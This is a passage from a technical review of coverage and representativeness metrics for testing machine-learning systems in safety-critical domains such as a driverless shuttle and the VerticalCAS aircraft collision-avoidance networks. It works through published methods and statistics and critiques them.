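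The method also keeps the list of requirements manageable. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are 3,486,784,401 cells but only 1,710 pairs. There are 30,780 triples (1,140 ways of choosing three conditions times 27 value combinations), which is still a tiny fraction of the number of cells. Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 triples, which seems to be a mistake.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on images for a system that detects the car in front. The six conditions were weather, lane curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there was a vehicle ahead, and whether there was an oncoming vehicle. These make 70 pairs of values, but a vehicle on a one-lane road can't be in the second lane, so 69 are possible. They began with five existing images. A program then repeatedly chose the combination that would add the most missing pairs, and a simulator rendered it. After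 six more images, the 11 images covered every possible pair, although there are 72 possible combinations of all six conditions. The demonstration shows how to find and fill gaps with few new images, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the detector improved or whether the new images exposed any errors.

*Challenging Autonomy with Combinatorial Testing* (Diemert, Casey and Robertson, 2023) applies the same family of methods to whole scenarios. According to Stefani and colleagues, the paper's CACTus framework systematically models the input space of the ODD and then derives a scenario suite of manageable size, with expert judgement helping to reduce the number of parameters. They note that the framework does not quantify how representative the scenarios are of that space. A suite can also reach 100% pairwise coverage without varying a parameter that the experts removed.

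### Comparing the training data with the place of use

All the figures so far compare data with a list of everything that could occur. Many of those combinations may never occur where the system will work, and a model might do well without them. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore compare two data sets with each other. Let S be the training data and T the data from the place where the model will be used. Their metric, set-difference coverage, is the share of t-way combinations in T that are absent from S:

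Set-difference coverage(T \ S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| ÷ |Tₜ|

A lower figure is better, despite the name. It is 0% if the training data contain every combination in the target data and 100% if they contain none of them.

The main experiment uses satellite images of California, some with an aeroplane and some without. One set has 21,151 images from the south and the other has 10,849 from the north. The researchers described each image by 12 numbers, such as its average redness and how much its brightness varies, and divided each number's range into three bins. They then counted pairs of one binned number and the correct label, "plane" or "no plane". There are 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

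| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Of those, absent from the other set | 1 (2%) | 8 (12%) |
| A model trained here and used on the other set | loses accuracy | no loss |

The smaller set was better for training, which is surprising if you expect more data to help. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues say in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the metric could have predicted this result. The missing pairs also explain it. All eight involve pictures with a plane, and four of them combine a plane with low average red, green, blue or brightness. The southern model's training data had no plane in a picture as dark as some of the northern ones.

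That is a persuasive diagnosis, but it tests the metric on only two cases, south to north and north to south. Random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. Kuhn himself says that understanding how these differences relate to accuracy will take much more work.

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, also used the metric to choose extra training images. Their southern model was right on 93% of the northern images, against a target of 98%. They found northern images with five-way combinations missing from the south, moved them into the training set, and tested on the remaining northern images. For comparison, they moved the same number of randomly chosen images instead.

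| Northern images added to the training data | Accuracy, images with missing combinations | Accuracy, random images |
|---|---|---|
| 146 (combinations that include the label) | 96% | 95% |
| 157 (all combinations) | 97% | 95% |

The gain is impressive for images that add less than 1% to the training set, but part of the advantage over random images may come from the test set. The chosen images were moved from the test set to the training data, and Cody, Adams and colleagues expected such images to be difficult to classify. Removing 146 images that the model would have got wrong from a test set of 10,849 raises accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, even if the model learns nothing from them. That is enough to account for the whole gap in the first row and much of the gap in the second. Comparing both methods on a common test set, from which neither takes training images, would show how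 much of the advantage comes from training.

Treating a combination as covered after one appearance may also be too lenient for training data. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that tests need to include a combination only once to reveal a deterministic software fault that it triggers. A model learns by repetition, though, and one example may hardly change its behaviour. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, they varied how unevenly the training data covered the combinations. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the imbalance grew, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Set-difference coverage can therefore identify combinations a model has never seen, but a score of 0% does not establish that it has seen any combination often enough.

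### Wiesbrock's objection

Pairwise suites ignore how often each condition occurs. In September 2026, Wiesbrock argued that this makes them unsuitable for evaluating systems based on machine learning, because these systems will always make some errors and testers can judge them only statistically. For example, combinatorial selection picks roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted cats, whatever their proportions on the street. He reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial ones in his own experiments on a simple example.

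He is right about failure rates. Five of the shuttle's 20 tests are in snow, so a shuttle that always fails in snow and never fails otherwise passes 75% of them, even if it snows during only 1% of its service. Reweighting by weather would correct that figure, but the testers cannot reweight by full combinations of conditions, because they have results for only 20 of the 2,880.

Combinatorial suites are meant to find faults rather than estimate failure rates, and the equal proportions help with that. Twenty trips drawn in the true proportions would have an 82% chance of including no snow, whereas the array includes five tests in snow, from which the developers learn that the shuttle can't cope with it.

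The reply is strongest for conventional software, where a failed test leads engineers to a defect they can repair. Wiesbrock points out that nobody can trace a misclassified image to the place in the network where it went wrong, and that an error rate of one in 10,000 might be acceptable anyway. If the shuttle had failed just one of its snow tests, the developers would not know whether snow was a real weakness or the failure was one of the occasional errors that any such system makes. They would have to run many more tests in snow while varying the other conditions, and the size of the suite would depend mainly on how small a weakness they wanted to detect.

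## How should continuous conditions be divided, and what happens as their number grows?

Testers can count pairs and triples only if each attribute has a short list of values. Rainfall, speed and the distance to the nearest cyclist vary continuously, so developers must first divide each range into bins, as they did with the shuttle's speed. The number of cells is the product of the bin counts, so narrower bins produce more cells.

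### Narrower bins, lower scores

If the shuttle's developers have 1,000 recordings spread uniformly at random over the ranges of these three attributes, their coverage depends heavily on how finely they divide those ranges.

| Bins per attribute | Cells | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 12% |
| 40 | 64,000 | 1.6% |

Halving the bin width in all three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The same recordings can fill at most eight times as many cells as before, and usually fill far fewer, so the coverage figure either falls or stays the same.

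Developers who want a good score have a reason to choose wide bins, but the uniformity hypothesis is more plausible for small cells, which is a reason to choose narrow ones. An aircraft system shows how the hypothesis can fail. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. They calculated a table of scores for 36.4 million states, then trained neural networks to imitate it, which cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB.

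The table gives the same advice everywhere in a cell, which is the set of points nearest to one grid point. A network is a continuous function of its inputs, and its advice can change anywhere inside a cell. The networks' advice matched the table's 94.9% of the time.

### Each new condition multiplies the work

If each attribute is divided into ten bins, three attributes make 1,000 cells, six make a million and ten make ten billion. Testing each of the ten billion cells once would take about 317 years at one test per second. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

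Adding attributes also affects methods that never count cells, because it moves data points farther apart. If data are spread evenly, a tenth of one attribute's range contains a tenth of the data. With ten attributes, a box that contains a tenth of the data has to span 79% of every range (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.1). A test's nearest neighbours may then differ greatly from it in several respects.

### A collision-avoidance system, step by step

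In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a way to keep the number of cells manageable. Their paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turns EASA's completeness requirement into a procedure in which every cell that remains after the reductions must contain at least one data point. They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS.

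The first step is grouping, or merging attributes that describe similar things. For example, precipitation type and intensity could become a single attribute, provided that merging them hides no difference that matters for safety. Stefani and colleagues did not need this step because they had only five variables.

The next step is dependency analysis. Some variables depend on each other through physics, so an exact formula can rule out combinations of their values. Others are only statistically related, and a model of that relationship can show that a combination is unlikely but can't rule it out. If the criterion requires every cell to be covered, unlikely cells still count unless the certification authority agrees to ignore them. In VerticalCAS, the important dependencies are physical.

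The third step turns those dependencies into constraints. A near mid-air collision here means less than 100 ft of vertical separation, and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. If τ is the time until the two aircraft are closest, the greatest altitude difference that can still end in a conflict is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

With ten seconds left this is 633 ft, and with about 26 seconds or more left it is the full 1,500 ft of the ODD. The second constraint removes vertically diverging encounters, in which the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

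For the fourth step, binning, Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins where a variable matters more for safety. In this demonstration they kept the bin width constant within each variable and set the altitude bins to 30 ft, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after collapsing two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
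| Own vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0–60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The last step is to count the cells that contain data. The 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, with an average of about 305 rows per occupied cell. The two constraints then reduced the number of cells to 76,416, of which the data occupied 2,001, or 2.62%.

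The output also lists the 74,415 empty cells, which testers can turn into new scenarios. One simulated encounter can pass through up to 60 time bins, so filling all the empty cells would take at least 1,241 encounters. Some cells are hard to reach, such as one with the intruder 30 ft above and two seconds to go. A working system avoids that state, so the tester has to start the simulation there.

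Stefani and colleagues cite a model by the software engineer Jeffrey Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a cell meets only the first requirement.

### Do the collapsed variables matter?

Stefani and colleagues summarise their result as a reduction of roughly 60%, but that figure covers only the effect of the constraints. They had already removed 99.7% of the cells by collapsing two variables, which rests on a judgement about which variables matter. They collapsed the previous advisory because it keeps successive advice consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter, and the other variable because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios.

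The first reason is weak because the previous advisory determines which network runs. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a vertical system with the same structure. If the previous advisory has one bin, a cell counts as covered once any of the nine networks has been run on that geometry. Data from a single network could reach 100% coverage even if the other eight had never run. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the previous advisory also determines which advisories VerticalCAS may issue next, so it affects the output directly.

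Restoring the nine bins gives 1,728,000 cells. Coverage would then lie between 0.37% and 3.36%, depending on how many different previous advisories each occupied cell contains.

The second reason is better, but it limits the result to intruders in level flight. Unlike the shuttle's developers, who can keep it off the road in snow, a pilot can't choose which aircraft to meet. Julian and Kochenderfer made the same simplification in their safety analysis and left the intruder's vertical rate to future work. If all 32 vertical-rate bins were restored as well, the existing data would cover between 0.01% and 0.1% of the 55,296,000 cells.

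### Can diverging aircraft be ignored?

Keeping every cell whose midpoint satisfies both constraints gives exactly 76,416 cells, so we can calculate how many cells each constraint removes. The rule about diverging aircraft removes half of the 192,000 cells, and the altitude limit removes another 19,584. By the same arithmetic, about 1,100 of those 19,584 contain some states from which a conflict is reachable, because a cell can straddle the limit. Removing them slightly breaches Stefani and colleagues' principle of removing only cells that are provably infeasible or non-critical.

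The diverging cells are a larger concern. Of the 6,455 occupied cells, 4,454 (69%) fell outside the constrained space. The data filled 3.9% of the removed cells but only 2.6% of the remaining ones. A plausible explanation is that successful advice makes aircraft diverge, so simulated encounters spend much of their time in the states the rule removes.

The two constraints also rest on inconsistent assumptions about the aircraft's motion. Under the altitude limit, the aircraft may climb or descend at its maximum rate, whatever it is doing now, but under the diverging rule it keeps going in its current direction. Suppose the aircraft is 200 ft below a level intruder and descending at 100 ft/min, with 20 seconds to go. The altitude limit is then 1,167 ft, so the state can lead to a conflict, but the diverging rule excludes it.

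If the aircraft then accelerates upwards at an eighth of gravity, it comes within 100 ft of the intruder's altitude in about 7.5 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer let it accelerate at up to about a third of gravity when there is no advisory to follow. Their training also penalised advice that reverses direction or sends the aircraft through the intruder's altitude, a penalty that would be unnecessary if such advice could never arise. Pilots add uncertainty because they may respond late and be accelerating against the advisory, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out.

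Under this rule, if a network wrongly orders a climb towards the intruder while the aircraft is still descending away from it, the error happens in a cell that nobody has to test. The rule has a reasonable defence, since the aircraft can't reach the intruder's altitude without first entering cells that the tests must cover. But those tests show only whether the system recovers from the wrong order, and by the time the aircraft reaches a tested cell there may be only seconds left.

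So diverging encounters can be dropped safely only with separate evidence that the system never turns them into converging ones. Dropping them is also unnecessary, because they can be tested more sparsely, an option Stefani and colleagues mention for less critical combinations. Making the bins twice as wide in all three dimensions would reduce the 96,000 diverging cells to 12,000. The rule also fails if the intruder can manoeuvre. An aircraft descending at 500 ft/min below an intruder descending at 2,000 ft/min counts as diverging, although the gap is closing at 1,500 ft/min.

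### Counting probability instead of cells

Another approach gives more weight to likely conditions. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, start from a probability distribution for each continuous attribute. They use k-means clustering to sort the attribute's values into k groups, so that each value lies close to the centre of its group, and use the centres as test values. Each test counts for the probability of its group, so coverage is the total probability of the groups tested.

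Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, applied the method to two scenarios at a recorded intersection. They described another road user by its speed, heading, lateral position and delay before starting. Using the recorded distributions instead of uniform ones cut the number of tests needed for the same precision by 83.23% in one scenario and 75.89% in the other.

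Probability coverage alone is too easy to achieve, because a single test represents 100% of the probability if developers put each attribute's whole range into one section. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore also limit the variance within sections, which measures how far real values lie from the value tested. They call the result a measure of residual risk, but it measures only how coarse the tests are and doesn't include the probability of harm.

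That limit brings back the curse of dimensionality. For an evenly distributed attribute, cutting the range from 0 to 1 into j equal sections leaves a variance of 1/(12j²) in each. Keeping the sum of these variances over four attributes below 0.02 takes five sections per attribute, or 5⁴ = 625 tests. Ten attributes need seven sections each, or 7¹⁰ tests, about 282 million. Using recorded distributions reduces these numbers, but the number of tests is still the product of the number of sections for each attribute.

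The method also gives rare conditions very little weight. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% as a possible threshold, which could leave uncovered 270 cells that each occur once in 100,000 scenarios. In its basic form the method treats the attributes as independent, and it cannot yet exclude particular combinations. Stefani and colleagues criticise it for ignoring interactions between attributes.

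In its simplest form, Latin hypercube sampling does not use probabilities. To run 100 tests, a tester divides every attribute's range into 100 slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values at random. Every slice of every attribute then contains exactly one test, however many attributes there are. With six attributes, however, the tests occupy only 100 of 10¹² cells. Even if each range is divided into ten wide bins, the tests fill on average 67 of the 100 pairs of bins for any two attributes, barely more than the 63 filled by ordinary random tests.

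According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace recommended this kind of sampling in a joint report, together with a check that each part of the ODD contains enough examples. The demonstration used only two categorical attributes, mission pattern and operating environment, and the authors judged the result by eye.

### Measuring the space around the data

Geometric methods measure how much of the domain lies inside or near the data, without dividing it into bins. In one such method, a tester finds the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point, and divides its volume by that of the domain. A new point inside the hull does not raise the score, even if it falls in the middle of an empty region. With ten attributes, 1,024 points at the corners of the domain would score 100% even with no tests in its interior.

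Christensen and colleagues measured this weakness on recorded states of the vertical collision-avoidance system. They excluded one region and measured the share of held-out points from it that each method wrongly placed inside the domain. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them. Their own method, which adds up a smooth bump around each data point, accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was also given the points to exclude. This experiment tested ways of drawing a domain's boundary, but a coverage figure based on a hull would count the same empty region as covered.

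Hirschle and colleagues (2024) studied geometric measures for machine-learning data in aviation, and Stefani and colleagues summarise the findings in a companion paper. One measure puts a sphere around each sample and compares the spheres' total volume with the domain's. The result depends on the radius and can exceed 100%, for example when overlapping volume is counted more than once.

A radius is very hard to choose when there are many dimensions. In ten dimensions, a sphere that just touches the walls of a cubic cell fills 0.25% of the cell, while one that reaches the corners has about 249 times the cell's volume. Any radius between these two could seem reasonable, and the coverage figure could vary by a factor of 100,000 depending on the choice.

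Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density estimation, which adds up bumps as Christensen and colleagues do and can identify thinly covered regions by their low totals. Stefani and colleagues call its scalability promising. But someone must choose the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps make most of a high-dimensional domain look empty, while wide ones hide real gaps.

Christensen and colleagues had this problem with only five dimensions and sparse data. They compared the region their method drew at a fixed threshold with the true region, dividing the volume the two share by the total volume they cover. The score was at most 0.029 with their default bump width and reached 0.591 with a narrower one. Calibrating the threshold on held-out data kept the share of wrongly excluded points at its target, but this does not show which gaps are real.

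Coverage by volume is more informative when the volume has been proved safe. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the volume of scenario space that developers have verified as safe, divided by the total volume. This doesn't require the uniformity hypothesis, because the proof applies to every point in the verified region. Julian and Kochenderfer did something similar for VerticalCAS by calculating every way an encounter could unfold within set limits on acceleration. They proved the system safe within those limits but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the limits. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves vertical collision-avoidance networks safe in some scenarios and maps the unsafe regions in others.

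These proofs are easier because the networks are small and the physics is simple. Each of Julian and Kochenderfer's nine networks has three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. The shuttle's camera feeds a network a very large number of pixel values, and no equation specifies which of those values show a cyclist in the rain.

### Covering small pieces completely

Developers can also start with a domain small enough to cover in full and extend it later. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for a shunting locomotive in a simulated copy of a Munich rail yard. They call each small domain a micro-ODD. The locomotive had to drive from one track to another in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

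They divided the route into four parts and represented obstacles as cubes. The cubes' edges ranged from 0.5 m, the smallest object the locomotive must recognise, to 3 m, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The driving software only has to know whether something is in the way, so they argue that cubes avoid the need for a complete list of animals and objects. Combining eight variants of the route's parts with seven cube settings, one of which was no cube, gave 56 runs.

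The locomotive detected cubes smaller than 2 m reliably but missed those of 2.5 m and 3 m, because the software's default settings did not group the sensor readings from large objects into one obstacle. A tester who assumed that large obstacles are easier to see might have tested only the 0.5 m cube and missed this fault. The locomotive also stopped unnecessarily for objects on a neighbouring track, which Schäfer and Cichon traced to a map with only 27 points for 1.5 km of line. When the track was clear, the locomotive drove past its destination because the software had no function for stopping there.

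So a small, fully tested domain can expose basic faults with few runs. But the result of 56 out of 56 runs applies only to that piece, and a cube may not represent something thin, such as a cable across the rails, very well. The number of pieces also multiplies as conditions are added, just as the number of cells does. Four kinds of weather, three of light and 15 routes would make 180 micro-ODDs and, at 56 runs each, 10,080 runs. To justify fewer runs, the developers would have to show that some of these conditions do not affect one another, for example that rain changes what the sensors detect in the same way on every route.

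## Do the data occur in the same proportions as the conditions in use?

Filling cells ensures that conditions are present, but not that they occur in the right proportions. Wiesbrock's dog and cat classifier scored 94% or 86% depending on the mix of test pictures, and about 90.7% on the real mix. To check proportions, testers need a target distribution, which gives the share each condition should have.

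### Where the target comes from

The target proportions depend on where and how people use the system. Two identical shuttles, one in Oslo and one in Seville, can have the same ODD, but the Oslo shuttle needs a much larger share of snow in its data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) follows an ISO standard in separating the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the system will meet in practice. It measures representativeness only where the two overlap.

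Stefani and colleagues rank expert knowledge among the last resorts, but their own demonstration relied on it and on engineering assumptions because real data take a long time to collect. They assumed that an aircraft's vertical rate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), since aircraft mostly fly at steady rates. But in their simulations, the avoidance system took over about 30 seconds before the closest approach and ordered one of a few climbs or descents. The system being tested therefore affected the distribution of its own inputs, which a normal distribution based on ordinary flight does not account for.

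They assumed that the time to closest approach is uniformly distributed, because it counts down steadily and the simulator records it at a fixed rate. This is reasonable, but almost any recording made this way will match a uniform distribution, so a good match on this variable is weak evidence that the data represent real encounters.

If the target is an expert's guess, a mismatch can mean that either the data or the guess is wrong. A wrong guess also distorts the results. Suppose the shuttle fails in 10% of trips in snow and 0.1% of other trips. If it snows on 1% of trips, the overall failure rate is 0.2%. If it snows on 5%, the rate is 0.6%. Developers with a limit of 0.5% would approve the shuttle if the expert guessed 1% and reject it if the expert guessed 5%.

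Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues respond by treating the target itself as uncertain. They combine the expert's estimate with observations from service:

Estimated share = (s × expert's share + times observed) ÷ (s + number of observations)

Here s is the number of observations that the expert's opinion is worth. Nobody knows s exactly, so the method uses a range, such as 5 to 20. Suppose an expert expects snow on 5% of trips, and the first ten trips have none. The estimated share of trips with snow is then between 1.7% and 3.3%. After 1,000 trips, ten of them in snow, it is between 1.0% and 1.1%, and the expert's opinion has little effect on the estimate.

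Their demonstration is less convincing than the idea. They invented a suite of 1,600 scenarios over 32 cells and deliberately included too many hard ones, for example by giving bad weather 1.4 times its normal weight. They compared the suite with the estimated target using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and runs from 0 to 1. The distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, so they called the suite highly representative despite its deliberate skew. The only counts they describe are the suite's own. If they also used these counts as the observations from service, they largely compared the suite with itself. The distance between the suite and the experts' distribution, calculated directly from their weights, is about 0.11.

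### Three statistics on one small table

Suppose the shuttle's developers have 100 recordings and a target for the weather.

| Weather | Target share | Recordings | Chi-squared term | Divergence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 70 | 1.67 | −0.092 |
| Rain | 25% | 20 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| Fog | 10% | 8 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Snow | 5% | 2 | 1.80 | 0.046 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100 | **4.87** | **0.031** |

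The chi-squared statistic adds up, over all bins, the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count. For clear weather this is (70 − 60)² ÷ 60 = 1.67. With four bins, the total would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time if the recordings came from the target distribution. The total here is 4.87, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that they did. A common rule is that every bin should have an expected count of at least five.

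With 1,000 recordings in the same proportions, however, the total would be 48.7 and the test would reject them. The mismatch is the same, but the larger sample makes it almost impossible to attribute to chance. The test checks for any difference at all, and with enough data it nearly always detects one.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the distribution of the data differs from the target distribution. Each bin contributes P × ln(P ÷ Q), where P is the target share and Q is the share in the data. For snow, this is 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) = 0.046. The total is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it does not grow merely because there are more data. The divergence is asymmetric, and in this direction it penalises data that lack conditions found in the target.

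Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from the chi-squared statistic. Stefani and colleagues define it for this purpose as the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of data points, so here it is √(4.87 ÷ 100) = 0.22. They propose the following ratings as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
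| Good | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The shuttle's weather data are therefore "excellent" by one measure and "moderate" by the other. The difference comes from the thresholds. When data are close to their target, V² is roughly twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a V of about 0.32. The ratings for V, used as defined, are much stricter than those for the divergence.

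### The verdict on 1.97 million rows

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues applied these statistics to the simulated encounters from which they had calculated cell coverage. They began with the chi-squared test, which the aviation regulator names as one acceptable method. They tried it with different numbers of bins on the vertical system's time to closest approach, which they knew to be nearly uniform. It rejected the data every time, so they dropped it as a criterion. Sample size is a good explanation for the rejections. The test also assumes that data points are independent, but successive rows from one simulated encounter are not independent.

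They then calculated the other two statistics for each variable, mostly with 100 bins. The last column below gives a recalculated V, for reasons explained after the table.

| Variable | Target | Bins filled | Divergence | V, as published | V, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude (vertical system) | normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| Own vertical rate (vertical) | normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
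| Time to closest approach (vertical) | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.013 (excellent) |
| Distance to intruder (horizontal) | uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
| Relative heading (horizontal) | uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) | 5.5 (fail) |

Data can cover most of a range without matching the proportions expected in use. For relative altitude, the data reach almost 90% of the bins, but most data points lie within 500 ft of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spreads over 2,800 ft in each direction. Stefani and colleagues say that the "fail" rating partly reflects their broad target, which was a guess, because realistic encounters are concentrated at small differences in altitude.

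They attribute the disagreement between "fail" and "good" to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins. The divergence is sensitive to empty bins, but the published V values do not fit their own definition. For the distance to the intruder, a divergence of 0.024 implies a V of about 0.22, but they report 0.021. Their discussion describes V as chi-squared divided by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom, which are 99 for 100 bins. The extra division by 99 makes V about ten times smaller, which accounts for the gap. Without it, relative altitude has a V of about 1.67, and both measures rate it "fail".

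The thresholds for V come from a convention for the undivided version, so if developers divide by the number of bins minus one, they can improve the rating by using more bins.

The disagreement would not have changed the final verdict on altitude. Stefani and colleagues' criterion considers the two statistics only if every bin contains at least one data point, and altitude fails that requirement. The figure of 89.65% cannot be a share of 100 bins, because that would be a whole percentage. They must have counted the filled bins using some other division of the range, which they do not specify.

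### Empty bins, wide bins and the floor

The divergence is infinite if a bin is empty in the data but has a nonzero share in the target. To avoid this, Stefani and colleagues give every empty bin a small share, or floor, of one in a million and rescale the rest. This floor is sensible because it is about the weight of a single row in a data set of their size, but the result depends heavily on it.

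Suppose the shuttle's two recordings labelled as snow were actually made in clear weather. The data would then contain 72 clear recordings and none in snow.

| Treatment of the weather data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Two recordings in snow | 0.031 (excellent) | 0.22 (moderate) |
| None in snow, floor of one in a million | 0.51 (fail) | 0.30 (moderate) |
| None in snow, floor of one in a thousand | 0.17 (moderate) | 0.30 (moderate) |
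| None in snow, fog and snow in one bin | 0.041 (excellent) | 0.26 (moderate) |

Relabelling two recordings moves the divergence from "excellent" to "fail". Merging fog and snow into one bin moves it back, although the developers still have no data in snow. With 100 equally likely bins and a minimum proportion of one in a million per bin, each empty bin adds about 0.09 to the divergence, so seven empty bins are enough for a "fail" even if the data fit perfectly everywhere else.

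Developers should therefore fix the bins, the floor and the thresholds before they see the results. Stefani and colleagues set the floor in advance and forbid adjusting the number of bins in order to pass. They plan to replace the general thresholds with stricter ones for variables that matter more for safety, which would make the ratings easier to defend.

### What checking one variable at a time misses

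The method compares each variable with its own target and does not check the joint distribution. Suppose half of the shuttle's service is in rain and half in darkness, independently of each other. If half of the recordings are in rain and darkness and the rest are in dry daylight, both variables match their targets exactly. But the data contain no rain by day or dry weather at night, which together make up half of the service.

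Pairwise coverage would find those two gaps, and Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to their separate completeness check. But that check tests only whether a combination occurs, so one recording of rain by day would close the gap while leaving far too few such recordings in the data. The same flight simulations filled most bins of each variable but only 3.36% of the combined cells, though the two measurements used somewhat different ranges.

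Testers can't calculate the share of a combination of conditions by multiplying the separate shares, because conditions depend on each other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of traffic, which is usually lighter at night. A target that ignored this would include too much heavy traffic in darkness, so representative data would appear to have too little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend testing how much the result changes under different assumptions when developers do not know the dependencies.

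### Attaching probabilities to the list of conditions

Giving every cell its own probability would solve the problem, but nobody can estimate ten billion probabilities one by one. Wiesbrock's proposal of September 2026 reduces the work by adding probabilities to an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD with their properties and relations. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON).

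The modeller first enters how often each condition occurs on its own, such as the yearly frequency of heavy rain in Germany. For wind speed, the modeller only has to name a standard family of distributions and its parameters, and the software calculates each bin's share. If someone later splits a bin, the software recalculates the shares.

The modeller then describes the dependencies. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 20% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 4% of the time. The modeller enters the rule that it snows only when it is cold, and the software finds a combined distribution that obeys the rule and keeps the original totals: cold with snow 5%, cold without snow 15%, and warm without snow 80%.

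Looser dependencies work similarly. For temperature and time of day, the modeller draws a curve that peaks around midday. The software searches for the combined distribution that keeps the totals for each condition and stays as close to the curve as possible. A noise setting then spreads the probability around the curve, and at the highest setting the two conditions become independent.

Wiesbrock demonstrates this on a driverless train, with models of weather, track, signals, level crossings, stations and forests. The software might sample a track of five sections, the first short and curving left, then pick an exact length and radius at random from the ranges those words stand for. Some of the probabilities are simple placeholders, and the model does not include the fact that cars tend to slow down near a crossing.

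The weak point of a PEON is how it models dependencies between conditions. Many joint distributions give each condition the same overall frequency, and the modeller picks one of them by choosing a curve and a noise setting. Wiesbrock suggests checking these choices against recorded data with correlation tests. Even without such data, writing the assumptions down lets a customer dispute them, which is harder when they are implicit in a collection of images.

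Wiesbrock's version of the uniformity hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than the conventional one, because only the failure rate has to be the same throughout a cell. This allows for a network that misses an occasional pedestrian for no visible reason. He admits that testers can hardly refine the cells systematically until the failure rate is uniform within each one, and recommends making them as fine as practical.

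The experimental support is limited so far. *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024) compared combinatorial test selection with selection from a PEON and found that the statistical make-up of the test set significantly influenced the measured performance. This confirms that the problem in the dog and cat example is real, but it does not show whether a PEON predicts failure rates in service. Wiesbrock, one of the researchers, lists a detailed trial on a concrete system as the next step.

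### When can the testers stop?

If testers draw their tests at random from a PEON, ordinary statistics gives the number they need. Wiesbrock takes a highest acceptable failure rate p₀ and supposes that the real rate p is about half of it. The number of tests is then

n ≥ [z₁₋α × √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² ÷ (p − p₀)²

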